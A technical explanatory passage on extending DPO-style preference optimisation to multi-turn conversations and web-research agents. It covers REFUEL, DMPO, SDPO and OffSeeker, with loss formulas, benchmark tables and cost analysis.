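Developers usually apply DPO to a conversation by treating everything before the last reply as a long prompt. Rafailov and colleagues did this with the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The prompt then includes earlier replies by another model. Even if the current model writes both of the final replies being compared, it is continuing a conversation that it might never have produced. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones.

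Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, avoids this by letting the model hold the whole conversation.

1. The current model $\pi_t$ talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn $h$.
2. It writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, at that turn.
3. It continues the conversation to the end from each reply.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations, giving $r$ and $r'$.
5. Training fits the change in the two replies' log-probabilities to the difference between the scores.

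For one pair of replies in state $s_h$, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s_h)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets how far each round can move the model. A single final score depends partly on luck in the later turns. Both continuations start from the same history and follow the same policy, however, so on average the difference in scores equals the difference in value between the two replies. A question that clears up a misunderstanding two turns later gets credit for it, which it would not if the reward model scored only the next reply.

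They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model with the starting model in 500 test conversations. The experiment also included variants of DPO that change the source of the conversation history separately from the source of the replies. The table gives win rates in per cent, and the average is over all five turns.

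| Method | History from | Replies from | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset | Dataset | Last | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | Dataset | Current model | Last | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | Dataset | Current model | Any | 57.4 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO | Current model | Current model | Last | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REFUEL, two rounds | Current model | Current model | Any | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

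Switching to the model's own replies raised DPO's average win rate by 5.9 points, and switching to its own history as well added another 2.0. With 500 conversations, each win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about 2 points, so the second gain is weak evidence by itself. But Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made the same switch with two other algorithms, REBEL and the policy-gradient method RLOO. At the fifth turn, training on the model's own history added 3.6 points with DPO, 3.6 with RLOO and 9.4 with REBEL. At the first turn, where there are no earlier replies, it added only 0.6 points with DPO and lowered the win rate with the other two. We would expect this if the benefit comes from practice at continuing conversations that contain the model's own earlier replies.

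REFUEL's further gain over DPO comes from a different loss as well as from training at every turn. REBEL uses the same kind of squared loss. When it was trained on only the last turn, with the model's own history, it averaged 54.2, against 56.3 for REFUEL after one round. So choosing earlier replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation probably added about 2 points. The 8-billion-parameter REFUEL model also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama at the fourth and fifth turns, though it was far behind at the first (55.2 against 70.4).

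The simulated user could have favoured REFUEL, because the same model played that role in training and testing. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing conversations and asked them in the same order, whatever the model replied. With REBEL, training on the model's own conversation history still raised the win rate, from 79.6 to 80.2 per cent on the Helpful and Harmless data and from 70.4 to 73.4 per cent on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks. REFUEL reached 82.8 and 79.6 per cent.

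Gao and colleagues' theory adds a condition to the coverage requirements for single responses. The training policy must cover the states a good policy reaches, as well as the good policy's replies in each state. Their upper bound on REFUEL's shortfall grows with the product of two ratios, which measure how poorly the training policy covers those states and replies. For example, a model that never steers a conversation towards a useful question will not learn how to use the answer, however many replies it samples at each turn.

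### Weighting the steps of an agent's run

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, and reading the results. A whole run is one trajectory. The standard derivation of DPO fails for trajectories. It relies on two responses to the same prompt sharing the same normalising sum $Z$, which then cancels. But $Z$ depends on the state, so it no longer cancels when the environment replies differently in two runs and they pass through different states.

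Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, get round this by changing the penalty. Their method, DMPO, penalises differences between the two models' occupancy measures instead of their action probabilities. A single $Z$ then applies to every state and action. Runs of different lengths would still contain it a different number of times, so DMPO also normalises for length. What remains is the DPO loss with a weight on the implicit reward of each action:

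$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of actions in the run and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten actions, the first has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first action counts. Early actions matter more because they affect which states the agent reaches later.

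Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on simulated online shopping, elementary science experiments and household tasks, and report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that DMPO only approximates the objective, because its derivation ignores a constraint on how often an agent can visit each state. A state contains everything that came before it, so an agent that visits it often must also visit the earlier states often. According to *SDPO* (2025), DMPO also counts the discount twice and normalises for length without a rigorous proof. SDPO instead selects segments of equal length from the two runs, starting from the turn that contained the error, so that $Z$ cancels directly.

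Shi and colleagues also argue that DMPO's penalty on occupancy draws an agent back towards the expert's path after a mistake. But the loss contains only states from the recorded runs. If no run includes a particular mistake, DMPO has no comparison that shows how to recover from it, so any ability to recover has to come from generalisation.

*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does use the agent's own failures. A fine-tuned agent attempts each task, and its failed runs become the rejected ones. Training gives more weight to turns whose text has a low average probability per token under the reference model, on the assumption that earlier training neglected them. Weighted preference optimisation does the opposite, giving less weight to text that is improbable under the model. Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of a mistake,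 since an agent that confidently searches for the wrong person would get a low weight at the turn that needs correcting. Zhao and colleagues report competitive results on several agent benchmarks.

They also describe GiGPO, an online alternative that extends GRPO by grouping attempts which reached the same state in the environment. Like the tree search, it can then compare actions taken from the same point.

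### A research agent trained offline on its own runs

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful runs by other models. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. DPO on these pairs is offline, but the fine-tuned agent produced every attempt, so the pairs include its own mistakes and any recoveries that worked.

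The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that other researchers trained with online reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
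| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent does not need online reinforcement learning, and the scores support that for agents of this size. But the scores don't show that offline DPO replaces what online training adds, because the two agents also learned from different demonstrations. Before DPO, OffSeeker already matched or beat WebExplorer on two benchmarks. DPO then added 1.0 to 3.9 points.

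In the same comparison, the effect of online training varied among other fine-tuned agents. Reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-V2, which has 30 billion parameters, from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA and from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH. For DeepDive-9B, it made little difference on the two BrowseComp tests and added 3 points on XBench-DeepSearch. The agents differ in size, data and length of training, so we can't tell from these figures why one gained so much more than the other.

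The offline method is cheaper. In a trial with GRPO, Zhou and colleagues spent about \$350 on search requests over 50 updates, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that WebExplorer's full training cost more than \$2,900 in searches, and put their own cost at zero. That figure leaves out the searches needed to produce the training runs. Four attempts yield at most four pairs, so 21,000 pairs require at least 21,000 attempts. The GRPO trial made about 51,000 attempts, so at the same cost per attempt, the searches for OffSeeker's pairs would have cost at least \$140. However, a developer pays this only once, and Zhou and colleagues have published the pairs for others to use.

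DPO may also have missed some of the runs that offer the most practice in recovery. It had a limit of 48,000 tokens, while fine-tuning used sequences of up to 128,000, so longer runs were either cut short or left out of DPO. The comparison did not include DPO with refreshed pairs, in which the DPO-trained agent attempts the tasks again and trains on the new pairs. This would take roughly as many resources as the first set, and would show whether an agent gains from practising in the states it reaches after training.
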